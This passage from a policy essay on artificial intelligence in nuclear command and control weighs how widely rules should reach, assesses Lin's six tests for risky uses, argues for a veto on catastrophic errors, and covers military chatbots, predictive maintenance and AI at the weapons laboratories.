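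A boundary around the launch decision would not cover the tracking software, and one around NC2 and NC3 would cover it only for some uses. Situation monitoring includes information on "forces and possible targets", so the second boundary would cover a tracker that Strategic Command used to aim nuclear weapons. It would not cover the same tracker if the Navy used it only to follow submarines for attack with conventional torpedoes, though the country that owned the submarines might see little difference.

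An AI submarine tracker is dangerous when it works well. Testing would make it more accurate and so more threatening, whereas the owner of an AI warning program can reduce the risk of false attack warnings by testing it, adding human checks or deciding not to install it. An inaccurate tracker could also cause trouble if the opponent believed it worked, since governments act on what they think their rivals can do.

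A state has less control over the trackers that threaten its own forces. It would need its rivals to hold back, and Lin doubts that states could verify an agreement to do so. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but an inspector can't tell what a computer does without examining the code it runs, and a government could disguise that code. Lin's claim that many uses of AI are benign does not cover this danger.

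### Disabling missiles before launch

Militaries call measures that stop a missile before it takes off "left of launch" because they come before the launch on a timeline that runs from left to right. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, which is highly critical of the idea, traces the term's first public use to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defense. The methods now include cyberattacks, sabotage, and air or missile strikes on launchers. About five years after the memo, a missile defense review under President Trump gave attacks on enemy missiles the same status as interceptors and protective measures such as hardening. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this amounted to a first-strike capability.

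The idea of disrupting an enemy's nuclear forces is much older than modern AI. According to Ford, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit in 1982–83 that explored jamming Soviet communications networks and inserting false signals into them. He thinks AI could make nuclear command systems easier to attack, and that defenders would use AI to detect attacks. A defender might wrongly conclude that an attack had begun and launch its weapons for fear of losing control of them. It might also miss a real attack and lose the ability to respond.

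In a left-of-launch system, AI would estimate which missiles an opponent was about to fire and where they were. A wrong estimate could lead a state to attack a nuclear-armed opponent that had no intention of launching. Even a reliable system would be dangerous, because the opponent might fear losing its missiles at the start of any crisis and fire them sooner.

The New Republic illustrates the risk of error with Rhombus Power, an American company that sells prediction software to the military. Its product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which roughly 25,000, or 78 percent, were correct. Unless we know what the predictions were about, that figure is little help in judging the risk of using the software to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. A program that predicted every day that no country would launch a nuclear missile would have a perfect record so far but be useless. Company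 officials gave Politico an example of the software reducing nuclear risk, saying it had helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like nuclear escalation but wasn't. The article bases its broader claim, that AI is coming to the nuclear arsenal, on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, which are better evidence of interest in AI than of what the systems can do.

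A boundary around NC2 and NC3 would include only part of a left-of-launch system. Predicting a launch is situation monitoring, which is inside the boundary, but the people who hack or bomb the launcher may belong to cyber or missile-defense forces, which are mostly outside it. A state could therefore require an officer to check every prediction and still have no rule about how quickly an attack could follow. The narrowest boundary would exclude the whole system because the attacker doesn't use a nuclear weapon, while the widest would include all of it.

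### A chatbot's summary in a nuclear plan

Shanahan also worries about what he calls indirect pathways, through which AI outside the nuclear command system affects decisions inside it. Examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify objects in images, and chatbots that help staff analyze a mission. The people who make nuclear decisions may not know that AI has influenced what they read.

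Suppose an intelligence analyst with no nuclear duties asks a chatbot to summarize forty reports on a foreign air base. According to one report, crews at the base "may have rehearsed" loading nuclear weapons. The chatbot leaves out "may have". A second analyst copies the chatbot's sentence into an assessment and sends it out under the agency's name. The assessment reaches nuclear planners, who write an option to strike the base early in a war. Nobody in nuclear command has used AI, and the planners think they are reading a human analyst's judgment.

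Human analysts drop qualifications too, and Shanahan accepts that some of AI's incremental effects may be much the same as before. In peacetime, planners would often have time to check the original report. The risk would be greater if several agencies used the same model and repeated the same mistake, because planners might mistake the agencies' agreement for independent confirmation. Shanahan also worries about AI agents that act across networks without supervision and errors that spread from one system to the next.

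A rule covering only the launch decision would not apply to the summary. Whether a rule covering NC2 and NC3 applied would depend on its wording. A ban on AI in NC3 systems would not apply, because the chatbot ran on another agency's computer. A rule about the information that enters nuclear planning would work better. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI, which produces text or images, in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

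Such a disclosure rule avoids the need for a list of every chatbot in the government. But it works only if analysts keep the label each time they copy the text. Staff also now use AI for so much routine writing that almost every document might carry the same label, and planners would soon ignore it. A label would be more useful if it identified which judgments came from a model and named the person who had checked them against the original reports.

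### What the widest boundary would cost

Only the widest boundary covers all these cases, which seems a strong argument for using it, but it also covers much else. Shanahan describes a "staggering" number of networks, sensors and platforms outside NC3 that feed or could feed into the nuclear enterprise. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's plan for connecting its conventional command networks also includes links to NC3 where appropriate. If the boundary also takes in power supplies, commercial satellites and telephone companies, it's hard to name a large military system that certainly falls outside it.

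A sensible rule for launch orders could be unworkable across such a large area. Suppose a government required a person to approve every AI output before anyone acted on it. Navies already let some shipboard guns fire automatically at incoming missiles, as Ford points out, because a crew may not have time to approve each shot. Commanders would demand an exemption for those guns, then for drone defenses and cyber defenses. Officials used to granting exemptions might also grant one for a warning system in NC3, where the rule mattered most. A rule weak enough to avoid this problem would be too weak for nuclear command.

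Enforcement would also be harder. Auditors could work through a list of about 250 NC3 systems, even if they disputed some entries, but nobody could list everything that might disturb a nuclear decision, especially since that would depend on how an opponent interpreted events.

Shanahan mostly wants this wider area studied, and would add limits or bans where the studies showed they were needed. He wants assessments of how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and he wants senior leaders to see them. He acknowledges that no existing model or simulation can reproduce the whole command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and war games would help but would not be enough.

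It therefore makes sense to set strict rules for the launch decision, require system-by-system approval within NC2 and NC3, and impose a lighter duty beyond them. Before adding AI to Aegis, for example, the Navy might have to assess how the resulting launches would look to a nuclear-armed opponent, but nuclear commanders would not have to approve each shot. The rules would then be weakest where Ford sees the greatest danger, and a busy program office could easily treat the assessment as a formality. A government could reduce that problem by reserving the full assessment for systems that can strike, track or blind another state's nuclear forces. Far fewer systems would qualify than if it covered everything connected to those forces, though it would still miss the chatbot's summary.

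## Six tests for sorting a use

To approve AI in nuclear command one system at a time, officials need a way to tell acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. Lin offers a checklist of six tests and argues that a use is less risky if it passes one or more of them. He says the checklist is a starting point for discussion.

### The tests and the reasons for them

The stakes should be low. Lin's usual example is predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that technicians can replace it shortly beforehand. If the estimate is wrong, they might throw away a good pump. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* recommends starting with uses like this partly because a military can learn how its AI fails while the failures do little harm.

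It also helps if companies already use AI for something similar, such as choosing routes. A delivery company finds out every evening whether its vans arrived on time and how much fuel they burned, so it has good measures of whether the software works. A military can build on that experience. Lin warns that civilian experience has limits. Delivery companies don't have to plan around air defenses, for example.

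People should have enough time to review the output. Lin contrasts choosing targets in advance with choosing them in real time. But extra time does little good if reviewers can no longer spot mistakes. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) warn in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a report the US State Department commissioned from the research organization CNA, that people who rely on AI for a long time may stop looking at its output critically and miss all but the most obvious malfunctions.

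Someone should be able to check the AI's output against the facts. A photograph may show whether a missile launcher is at certain coordinates, but not whether a foreign leader intends to attack. In his slides, Lin requires only that a check be possible "in principle if not in practice", but in his article he also calls for accurate and timely data. The stricter version seems better for a crisis, when a fact that nobody can establish within the hour is not much help.

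The AI should be separable from the rest of the system, so that people can turn it off and keep working. A unit that uses AI to schedule crew training could go back to scheduling by hand if its staff still knew how.

The last test is whether some safeguard would limit the damage from the worst failures. Lin says the dangerous conditions must be recognizable and few, presumably because nobody could build a monitor for hundreds of them. He also wants the monitor to be independent of the AI. If both relied on the same faulty data, they would probably make the same mistake.

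### Lin's trial table

Lin applied the tests to the five functions of nuclear command in what he called a "strawman assessment", a rough version for others to criticize.

| Test | Force management (6) | Situation monitoring (~4) | Planning (5) | Decision-making (1) | Force direction (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes are relatively low | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial world does it too | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but | Yes |
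| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Output can be judged against fact | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| AI can be separated from the rest | Yes | Depends | Sometimes | No | No |
| Means exist to limit the worst failure | Yes | Depends | Yes | No | No |

He does not explain the numbers beside the functions, but they look like tallies. They match a count that gives one point for "yes", "yes, but" and "usually", and half a point for "sometimes" and "depends".

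Some of the answers are surprising, partly because each function contains too many different jobs for a single answer. Planning passes the test for low stakes, although a mistake in a war plan would matter enormously if a president chose that plan. Lin may have meant that planners have time to find the mistake, but that is a separate test. Situation monitoring passes the test for review time, which seems right for an analyst comparing this week's photographs of a missile base with last week's, but wrong for an officer with a few minutes to assess a missile warning. Force management passes every test, even though Lin's definition includes protecting warheads from thieves as well as booking training sessions.

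Judging particular uses can give quite different results. Hruby and Miller charted five uses of AI by risk and benefit, and colored them by their likely effect on stability between nuclear-armed states. They rated automated retaliation as the riskiest use in nuclear command, and fully autonomous nuclear weapons, which could pick their own targets, as highly risky too. They saw real benefits in early warning and decision support but wanted states to consider the risks closely. They rated reliable communication, meaning software that detects cyberattacks on the command network and reroutes messages around damaged links, as the safest and most beneficial use. Part of that network carries launch orders, so some of this software would fall under force direction, which has the second-lowest score in Lin's table.

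Applying Lin's tests to the rerouting software alone narrows the gap, because the software passes four tests and force direction as a whole passes two. The software fails on stakes, since a lost message could stop a valid order, and on review, since nobody has time to check each choice of route. But telephone and internet companies do similar work, operators can see whether a message arrived, and they could return to fixed routes if the AI failed. Sending the same message by several routes would also limit the damage from one bad choice. Hruby and Miller would still try the software in less dangerous military networks first, since AI that defends a network also gives hackers something new to attack.

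Their chart includes benefit, which none of Lin's tests covers. A use could pass all six and still not be worth adopting. For instance, Lin thinks militaries probably don't need AI to assess bomb damage from satellite photographs. But the chart has no units, and its positions rest on the judgment of the two people who drew it.

### Counting the passes

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes the tests as incommensurate, meaning that they have no common unit. Nobody can convert ten extra minutes of review into an amount of commercial experience, for example. Lin still concludes that a use is more likely to make sense the more tests it passes, and his table weights every test equally.

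Without weights, the table supports only a partial ranking. One function is clearly safer than another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. By that standard, force management is the safest and decision-making the least safe, but planning, situation monitoring and force direction have no fixed order. Planning does better than force direction on four tests but worse on whether people can check the output against fact, which planners can only sometimes do. Most people would probably still call planning safer, and they may well be right, but that judgment requires some view of how much each test matters.

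Adding is also a poor way to combine risks. A rough formula multiplies them:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody stops it in time × harm if nobody does

Counting how many tests each use passes can give the wrong answer about which is more dangerous. Commercial experience mostly helps to reduce the chance of an error. Time for review, checkable output and an off switch help people to stop one. Low stakes and independent safeguards reduce the harm. To use invented figures, suppose, generously, that passing each test other than low stakes cut the expected harm to a tenth, so that passing all five divided it by 100,000. If an error in a maintenance program wasted one technician's afternoon and an error in a launch program killed a million people, the second harm would be far more than 100,000 times greater. With the same initial chance of error, a launch program that passed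 those five tests would still be much more dangerous than a maintenance program that passed only the low-stakes test.

### A veto for catastrophic errors

Requiring a use to pass one or more tests is an even weaker standard than requiring it to pass many. Force direction passes two, because companies also send and authenticate important messages and an operator can compare a transmitted order with the original. Software that composed and sent launch orders by itself could pass the same two tests.

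In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin imagines an AI that launches intercontinental missiles and a safeguard that can disable any it launches by accident. He writes that the safeguard would make the AI less risky, but that this doesn't mean a state should entrust launches to AI. The distinction is sound, though a program manager who wanted approval could easily treat "less risky" as "safe enough".

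Lin also says that states should avoid a narrow set of uses "at all costs". Counting how many tests a use passes can't justify such an absolute prohibition. That requires a veto, a rule that rejects any use where an error could cause an irreversible catastrophe, regardless of its other merits. Shanahan gives some support for such a rule when he says there may be no better case than nuclear operations for the precautionary principle, which favors restraint when a possible harm is severe and poorly understood.

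The veto's scope would depend heavily on its wording. If it rejected any AI whose error could contribute to a nuclear war, it would cover almost everything, including a chatbot that summarized reports on a foreign air base. If it rejected only AI that could start a war by itself, it would rule out an automatic launcher but allow a warning display that might persuade a president to launch. A more useful version would reject a use if an error could lead to a nuclear launch before someone with independent information and enough authority had a realistic chance to prevent it. A spell-checker would pass this test and an automatic launcher would fail. Whether the warning display passed would depend on what else the president's advisers could consult.

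A veto can also reverse a ranking based on counting. In Lin's table, decision-making scores lower than force direction. But a president can, at least in principle, ignore a program that advises him, while nobody is in a position to ignore one that sends launch orders by itself.

One objection is that a veto holds AI to a standard of perfection, although people also make catastrophic mistakes. Rejecting software that made fewer of them would be more dangerous than using it. This is a serious argument, but someone would have to show that the software made fewer mistakes. A statistical rule of thumb is that it takes about three million trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below one in a million. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and there have been far too few nuclear crises to provide that many. The argument is much stronger for routine tasks,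 where records of human error exist and engineers can test the software on the same work.

It would make sense for officials to apply the veto first, then use Lin's tests to help decide how much testing and supervision each remaining use needs. That way, a good score could never outweigh a catastrophic risk.

### From a spell-checker to the launch codes

Lin's two extreme examples differ in the kind of software (a simple word-checker versus a large language model), the nuclear function (office work versus launching weapons), and what the software does without a person (suggesting a spelling versus potentially starting a war).

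The function of an AI system and how much it automates seem to affect how bad a failure could be more than the kind of software does. A chatbot that wrote the canteen menu at Strategic Command would be about as harmless as a spell-checker used on routine documents. But a simple spell-checker that automatically "corrected" the encrypted characters of an Emergency Action Message could make a valid order unreadable. A launch system that followed three handwritten rules could be as dangerous as ChatGPT with the launch codes. The kind of software still affects how a system fails and how easily engineers can test it.

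*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: collecting information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level, from 1, where the computer gives no help, to 10, where it acts without regard to people. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 it carries out the option unless a person objects within a limited time.

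The step from level 5 to level 6 is especially important for nuclear weapons, though a designer might describe both as human supervision. If an officer is asleep, cut off or undecided, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6.

Treating the stages separately also avoids giving a whole system one misleading label. A missile-warning network might be highly automated at the first stage and barely automated at the last. Hruby and Miller use simpler categories. A person "in the loop" makes the final decision, a person "on the loop" supervises, and a person "out of the loop" takes no part. They report that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, argued in February 2020 that people should be on the loop rather than in it when detecting nuclear missiles, because machines are faster. His proposal would have further automated the detection of missiles,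 but not the decision to launch them.

More automation does not always mean less human control. A lock that refuses an intruder without asking a guard is highly automated, and it makes unauthorized use of a weapon less likely. Inferring how people will behave from the level on paper is also risky. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes people's work instead of simply replacing it, and they judge designs partly by how they affect operators' workload, awareness, complacency and skill. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another researcher, agree with him that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems. An officer at level 5 who approves every suggestion within two seconds provides little more protection than he would at level 6. The levels are therefore better for describing what a design permits than for predicting how safe it will be.

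### What the six tests leave out

Lin's tests mostly concern what happens when AI fails, and Lin treats predictive maintenance as a model of low risk. McDonnell and colleagues also consider what happens when AI works, and they place maintenance among the uses with an uncertain effect on nuclear risk. Better maintenance would make a weapon less likely to fail when a president ordered its use. It would also keep more weapons ready at any moment, and they could not say whether this would make leaders more or less willing to escalate. Both assessments can be right, since Lin's is about the consequences of a mistake.

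McDonnell and colleagues reviewed earlier research and held two one-day workshops, where specialists discussed how American, Russian and Chinese forces with AI might interact in about 2035. They concluded that AI could lower nuclear risk by protecting weapons from accident and theft, helping forces survive an attack, giving leaders more time, and helping to calm a crisis. It could raise risk through technical failures, misuse, and leaders' misjudgments about military strength. They were uncertain about the effect of several uses, including planning and decision support, improvements to nuclear and conventional forces, and missile defense. A leader with a better missile shield, for example, might fear retaliation less and be readier to use nuclear weapons.

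Two of these lists contain possible uses of AI, while the list of dangers contains ways almost any AI could go wrong, so the same use can appear on both sides. Face or fingerprint recognition at a weapons store, for example, could keep intruders out, or it could malfunction and let them in. The scheme is good for finding out how a use might affect risk but less good for deciding whether to allow it. McDonnell and colleagues were wary of tidy classification. They recalled that scholars of war once tried to sort weapons into offensive and defensive ones and could not agree. Barbed wire, for example, is useful for defense but also helps attackers hold the ground they have taken.

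Lin's tests also don't directly cover tampering. An image classifier could pass most of them even if an enemy had poisoned its training data. A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would cover this. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a memo by a policy fellow, recommends that the government assess AI for nuclear command in three areas: confabulation (confident but false output), the way people work with the system, and information security. Several Pentagon bodies, Strategic Command and the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories would write the framework together. Oversight would be strictest where a failure could affect escalation or weaken deterrence.

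The tests in the FAS proposal would replace some of Lin's yes-or-no answers with measurements. Lin would have an official judge whether reviewers had enough time. Under the FAS proposal, testers could give the system to operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure, and count how many of its errors they caught. Specialists would attack the system to see how it and its operators reacted. This evidence would be much better than an official's impression, though the proposal sets no score at which a system should fail. The part on confabulation would be of little use for judging a tracking filter or an automatic launcher with handwritten rules, because confabulation is mainly a problem of generative AI.

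### Errors that spread between systems

Several systems could each pass all these tests and still be dangerous when connected. Shanahan argues that even a minor error in one AI system could spread to others and have much larger consequences. In a crisis, automation bias would make people less likely to notice the error.

McDonnell and colleagues give several hypothetical examples. In one, a program that watches an adversary's nuclear forces misclassifies routine movements as important, and a second program combines that output with other information into a warning for national leaders. The second program may work exactly as designed, but the leaders are still misinformed. In another example, one program finds the highest-ranking surviving official who can reach the nuclear forces and gives that person authority to launch, while another sends launch orders automatically. If the first program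 malfunctioned, the second could send an unauthorized order with little time for anyone to stop it.

Approving each program separately isn't enough, because the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of programs. If each is right 99 percent of the time and their errors are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent, for three programs and about 18 percent for twenty. False agreement could be worse. Suppose two warning programs each have a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm. If they use separate data and their errors are independent, both will be wrong together about once in 10,000 cases. If every false alarm comes from a fault in data they share, both will be wrong together once in 100. An officer who thought the programs were independent would underestimate the chance of a joint false alarm by a factor of 100.

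A new connection can also change how a system fares on Lin's tests. A maintenance program has low stakes while only technicians use it. If planners begin using its estimates of missile reliability to calculate damage expectancy, an error could affect a war plan, even though the program's code hasn't changed. The program would also become harder to switch off, because the planners would need another source for those estimates.

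Lin partly anticipates this objection. He says officials must judge the risk of AI function by function, but also that nobody can isolate nuclear command from AI failures elsewhere, including in conventional forces, commercial satellites and the information leaders receive. He doesn't turn this second point into a seventh test, but one could require each program's managers to record where its data come from and who uses its output, and to repeat the tests whenever either changes. That would catch the planners' new use of the maintenance program. It would help less with what Shanahan calls emergent behavior, in which fairly simple parts interact to produce results that nobody programmed, because a list of connections doesn't show how the parts will behave together.

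Ordinary software can pass on errors too, and the examples from McDonnell and colleagues show what could go wrong but not how likely it is. But errors in learned systems are often harder to predict or recognize, and so harder to stop before they spread. This is a good reason to keep connections few, especially between systems that leaders would check against each other.

### Uses that nobody can place yet

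Lin has a third group for uses that people don't yet understand well enough to classify. He calls this group important but does not list the uses in it. The answers "depends" and "sometimes" in his table suggest that the group could be large.

A use may be hard to place because the proposal is vague. "AI for situation monitoring" could mean a program that sorts photographs or one that announces an attack, and the people proposing it could quickly clarify which they mean. In other cases the purpose may be clear, but nobody has tested how the software fails or how operators respond to it. The effect may also depend on how an opponent reacts, as with missile defense, and testing the software would not reveal that.

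For uses that need testing, a military could run the AI alongside the existing method without letting anyone act on its output, and compare the two afterward. This would work well for predictive maintenance, because parts fail regularly and engineers would soon know which estimates were right. It would work much less well for software meant for a nuclear crisis. As McDonnell and colleagues point out, most available data come from peacetime, when an event can mean something different than it would in a crisis. They imagine a program that has learned to treat a massive cyberattack as possible grounds for a nuclear response. In a war that had already killed thousands, an enemy might choose a cyberattack over a missile strike to de-escalate, and the program could recommend nuclear retaliation. Years of successful peacetime trials might never expose that mistake.

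A use like that could stay in the third group indefinitely, so governments need a default for it. Where an error could contribute to a launch, the safer default is to leave the AI out until there is good evidence that it belongs there, because a nuclear strike can't be undone. This would delay some software that might have helped, but governments could still install it later.

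## Office work, maintenance, weapons science and advance planning

Banning AI from all office work and maintenance until years of evidence had accumulated would be excessive. People who defend AI in nuclear work usually start with office software and predictive maintenance, and often add weapons science and planning before a conflict. In all four uses, somebody normally has time to check the output before it can do harm.

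| Use | Input | What the AI does | Output | Usual check | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Notes, regulations, old documents | Suggests, summarizes or drafts text | A memo, slides or an order | The person who signs it | Usually a correction, sometimes a wrong instruction |
| Predictive maintenance | Sensor readings and repair records | Estimates when parts will fail | A list of parts to replace | Technicians | A wasted part, or a fault across a fleet |
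| Weapons science | Test data, simulations, requirements | Finds patterns, proposes designs | A design or a judgment about a warhead | Scientists, simulations, experiments | Lost time, or a wrong judgment about the stockpile |
| Advance planning | Maps, intelligence, weapon data | Compares routes, ranks targets | Part of a strike option | Planners and lawyers | A failed mission or a wrong target |

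### When help with wording becomes help with judgment

American military staff can now ask AI to write whole documents. In December 2025 the Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a website with a version of Google's Gemini chatbot. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on August 31, 2026, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). ChatGPT Mil lets staff upload files and build custom chatbots for particular jobs. The site may handle sensitive but unclassified information. At the launch, the department claimed that Gemini's use of Google Search results "dramatically reduces" the risk of false answers. A senior official has since reported more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

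People in nuclear units very probably have access to GenAI.mil. *Air Force Replaces Legacy AI Tools With GenAI.mil* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force, which operates the silo missiles and nuclear bombers, has made GenAI.mil its standard platform and closed its own chatbot. The Navy, which operates the missile submarines, told its commands to move to the platform by April 30, 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, says every combatant command now has access to some kind of AI (DefenseScoop, 2026), and Strategic Command is one of them. These reports don't show how often missile crews or nuclear planners use GenAI.mil, or for what. They can't properly use it on a war plan at present, because it runs on the department's unclassified network, according to Joint Base San Antonio. But the department's chief AI officer said in mid-2026 that the department was looking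 at higher classification levels (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

A writer who knows what he wants to say can quickly recognize a bad suggestion. If a captain types "maint" and the software offers "maintenance", he can see whether that is the word he wanted. He can also tell whether a rewritten paragraph keeps his meaning, though this takes longer. But if the software summarizes a regulation he has never read, he can't check the summary against what he knows, so he depends on the software for what the regulation requires as well as for how to phrase it. The line between wording and judgment seems best drawn at the point where the writer no longer knows enough to check the output. The amount of text matters little, since changing "adequate" to "excellent" in an officer's evaluation alters one word but could help decide who commands a missile squadron.

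Leaders across the US armed forces already use chatbots for evaluations, awards and counseling statements, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A colonel who has already judged a subordinate may use a chatbot only to improve his prose. But if he pastes in a list of duties and asks for an evaluation, the result isn't based on any observation of the subordinate's work. The Navy forbids users to enter personally identifiable information into GenAI.mil, which should discourage this, although a user can leave out the name. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some officials also worry about invented content and the Google results behind the answers.

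The example the department itself promotes goes well beyond wording. The department told Congress that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. By its account, a much larger staff would traditionally have needed six to nine months. An operations order tells units what to do, when, and with what support. The writers must have settled those questions themselves or accepted some of the software's answers, and the figures don't show which, or whether the order was any good. Staff officers often discover contradictions in a plan while arguing about how to word it, so some of the time they saved may have been useful. Mistakes do little harm in an exercise, and people are looking for them.

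Official paperwork can also be a safeguard. Edwards reports that the department is trying out AI agents on the documents officials need before they authorize new software. An agent can fill in such a form correctly from the supplier's description, even if the software doesn't match that description. If filling in the form used to make an engineer examine the software, automating it could end the examination without anyone deciding to. A reasonable rule for nuclear staff would let software rephrase what a person already knows, but require the person to read the original source for any claim about a weapon, a target or a colleague. This would also reduce the chance that a faulty chatbot summary reaches nuclear planners.

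### A part replaced early and a fault missed everywhere

Predictive maintenance combines sensor readings, such as an engine's vibration and oil temperature on every flight, with repair records that show when technicians removed each part and what was wrong with it. Engineers use the repair records to label each stretch of readings by whether the part failed within, for example, the next fifty flying hours. A program trained on these examples then estimates the chance that each working part will fail in its next fifty hours.

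Technicians still need a rule for acting on the estimate. On cost alone, they should replace a part early when:

chance of failure × cost of a failure > cost of replacing it early

If early replacement costs $20,000 and a failure in flight costs $400,000, replacement breaks even when a part has a 5 percent chance of failing in the next fifty hours. Nineteen out of twenty parts replaced at that threshold would have lasted the fifty hours, so some waste is normal even in a program that works. Early replacement also prevents anyone from finding out when the part would have failed, so a workshop has to examine the removed parts to learn whether the forecasts were any good.

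*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* cites the US Air Force's 2023 choice of an AI-enabled program as its official system for predictive maintenance. The choice shows that the Air Force had confidence in the method, but not how well the method works. A fair test would compare aircraft under the program with similar aircraft on the old schedule, counting unexpected failures and the healthy parts that technicians removed. Good results would apply better to bombers than to missiles or warheads, because aircraft fly often and wear out parts, which gives the program plenty of examples to learn from. A missile may sit in its silo for years and a warhead doesn't operate until it is used, so they provide far fewer examples.

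Specialists mostly agree that AI is suitable for maintenance. About 30 of them met in Washington in February 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) records a consensus that using AI for maintenance and force management carried little risk. That judgment, like Lin's low-stakes rating, seems right when technicians replace a part too early and for most single failures, but it is less convincing when the program misses the same fault in every missile at once.

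Suppose a supplier changes the seal in a valve, and the new seal slowly hardens in a way that no sensor measures. The program was trained only on the old seals, so it rates every valve as healthy. Technicians will find the problem if they still open the valves once a year. But if their commander has cut inspections because the forecasts had been accurate, the problem could spread through the whole force.

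Average reliability would not show whether missiles fail separately or because of a shared flaw. Suppose each of fifty missiles has its own separate 10 percent chance of failing. About 45 will work, and there is practically no chance that fewer than half will. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that one shared flaw disables all fifty, and otherwise all of them work. The average is still 45. A shared flaw in a fuel valve would undermine a state's ability to retaliate, but it would not make an accidental launch more likely. A shared flaw in a lock or a safety switch could weaken the protection against accidents and unauthorized use.

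Technicians could open a random sample of parts every year regardless of the forecasts, and return to full inspections whenever a supplier changed a component. The program would save somewhat less money, but that cost is small compared with the possible loss, and its users could find faults that the program had no way to detect.

### AI in the weapons laboratories

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, so its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have to judge warheads by simulating them, taking some apart, and running experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. AI could help interpret the results. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories, said in 2025 that they were using computing power to analyze diagnostic data and improve the design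 of experiments.

Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI in January 2025 to install OpenAI's models on Venado, a supercomputer that researchers from all three laboratories share. By August, OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed plutonium aging among the subjects the model would help study. The NNSA has since authorized its first cloud service for secret weapons data, with Amazon Web Services, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. In July, NNSA (2026) announced two more supercomputers for Los Alamos, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with Nvidia chips.

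Developers of commercial models never had the laboratories' secret data. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia says these models often fall short on questions specific to the weapons laboratories, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. He leads a project in which the three laboratories train a language model together without exchanging their data. Each laboratory trains a copy on its own records and shares only the resulting parameters. Software averages the three sets, and the laboratories resume training from the average. Their working prototype shows that the method is feasible, but not how well the model answers questions about weapons.

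Lin expects AI to bring "incremental improvement" in maintaining the stockpile. In his slides, he mentions adjustments to how much explosive power a warhead has for its weight, and to the use of insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. He thinks scientists have already explored the basic possibilities of weapon design well, so he considers qualitatively new weapons unlikely, such as a pure fusion bomb that needs no fission explosion to ignite it.

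Brandon Williams, who now heads the NNSA, promises more in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026). He writes that the Genesis Mission, a White House program linking the national laboratories' supercomputers with AI, will lead to better warhead designs, new materials and faster production. He wants to be able to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin, since a new weapon can combine old principles. Williams's claim is mostly about speed, which could matter strategically even if the physics stayed the same. He argues that speed would discourage rivals from seeking an advantage with new weapons of their own. A rival might equally build more weapons before the Americans did, and Williams offers no evidence that it wouldn't.

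His main example is Aires Tide, an eleven-foot vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet in flight. Engineers gave the requirements to a commercial AI model, which produced thousands of initial designs. Simulations on Livermore's El Capitan supercomputer narrowed these down, the engineers and the model refined the remaining designs, and people made the final choice. A 3D printer then made the metal body. In May 2026 scientists dropped the vehicle from 32,000 feet in two successful tests.

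NNSA (2026) says the project was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. These are the agency's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which Williams credits with much of the saved time. Aires Tide is also easy to check, because a drop test shows directly whether the vehicle holds together. The laboratories can't explode a new warhead to check the model unless the United States resumes nuclear testing, so they would have to rely on simulations and partial experiments for the final stage.

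AI has made it harder to get the chips those simulations need, which can calculate with very large and very small numbers without losing accuracy to rounding. Sandia's managers told Reuters they were worried about getting enough of them while chipmakers concentrate on AI, which needs less precision. An analyst says in Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are by some measures worse at such calculations than their predecessors. Nvidia says it remains committed to scientific computing, and Sandia is testing another company's chips. If the shortage continues, the laboratories could have more AI proposals than they can check properly.

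An error in early design work usually does little harm. If a simulation wrongly rules out a good shape for a test vehicle, engineers still have many others. A similar error could do more harm in assessing the stockpile. Suppose a program sorts thousands of measurements from aging warheads and discards one strange reading as noise, when it was the first sign of a defect in an entire warhead type. Scientists might then certify weapons that don't work. A false finding of decay could lead to an expensive replacement or strengthen calls for new nuclear tests. Using AI to suggest what scientists should examine next therefore seems much safer than using it to decide what they can ignore.

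### Errors that wait in a war plan

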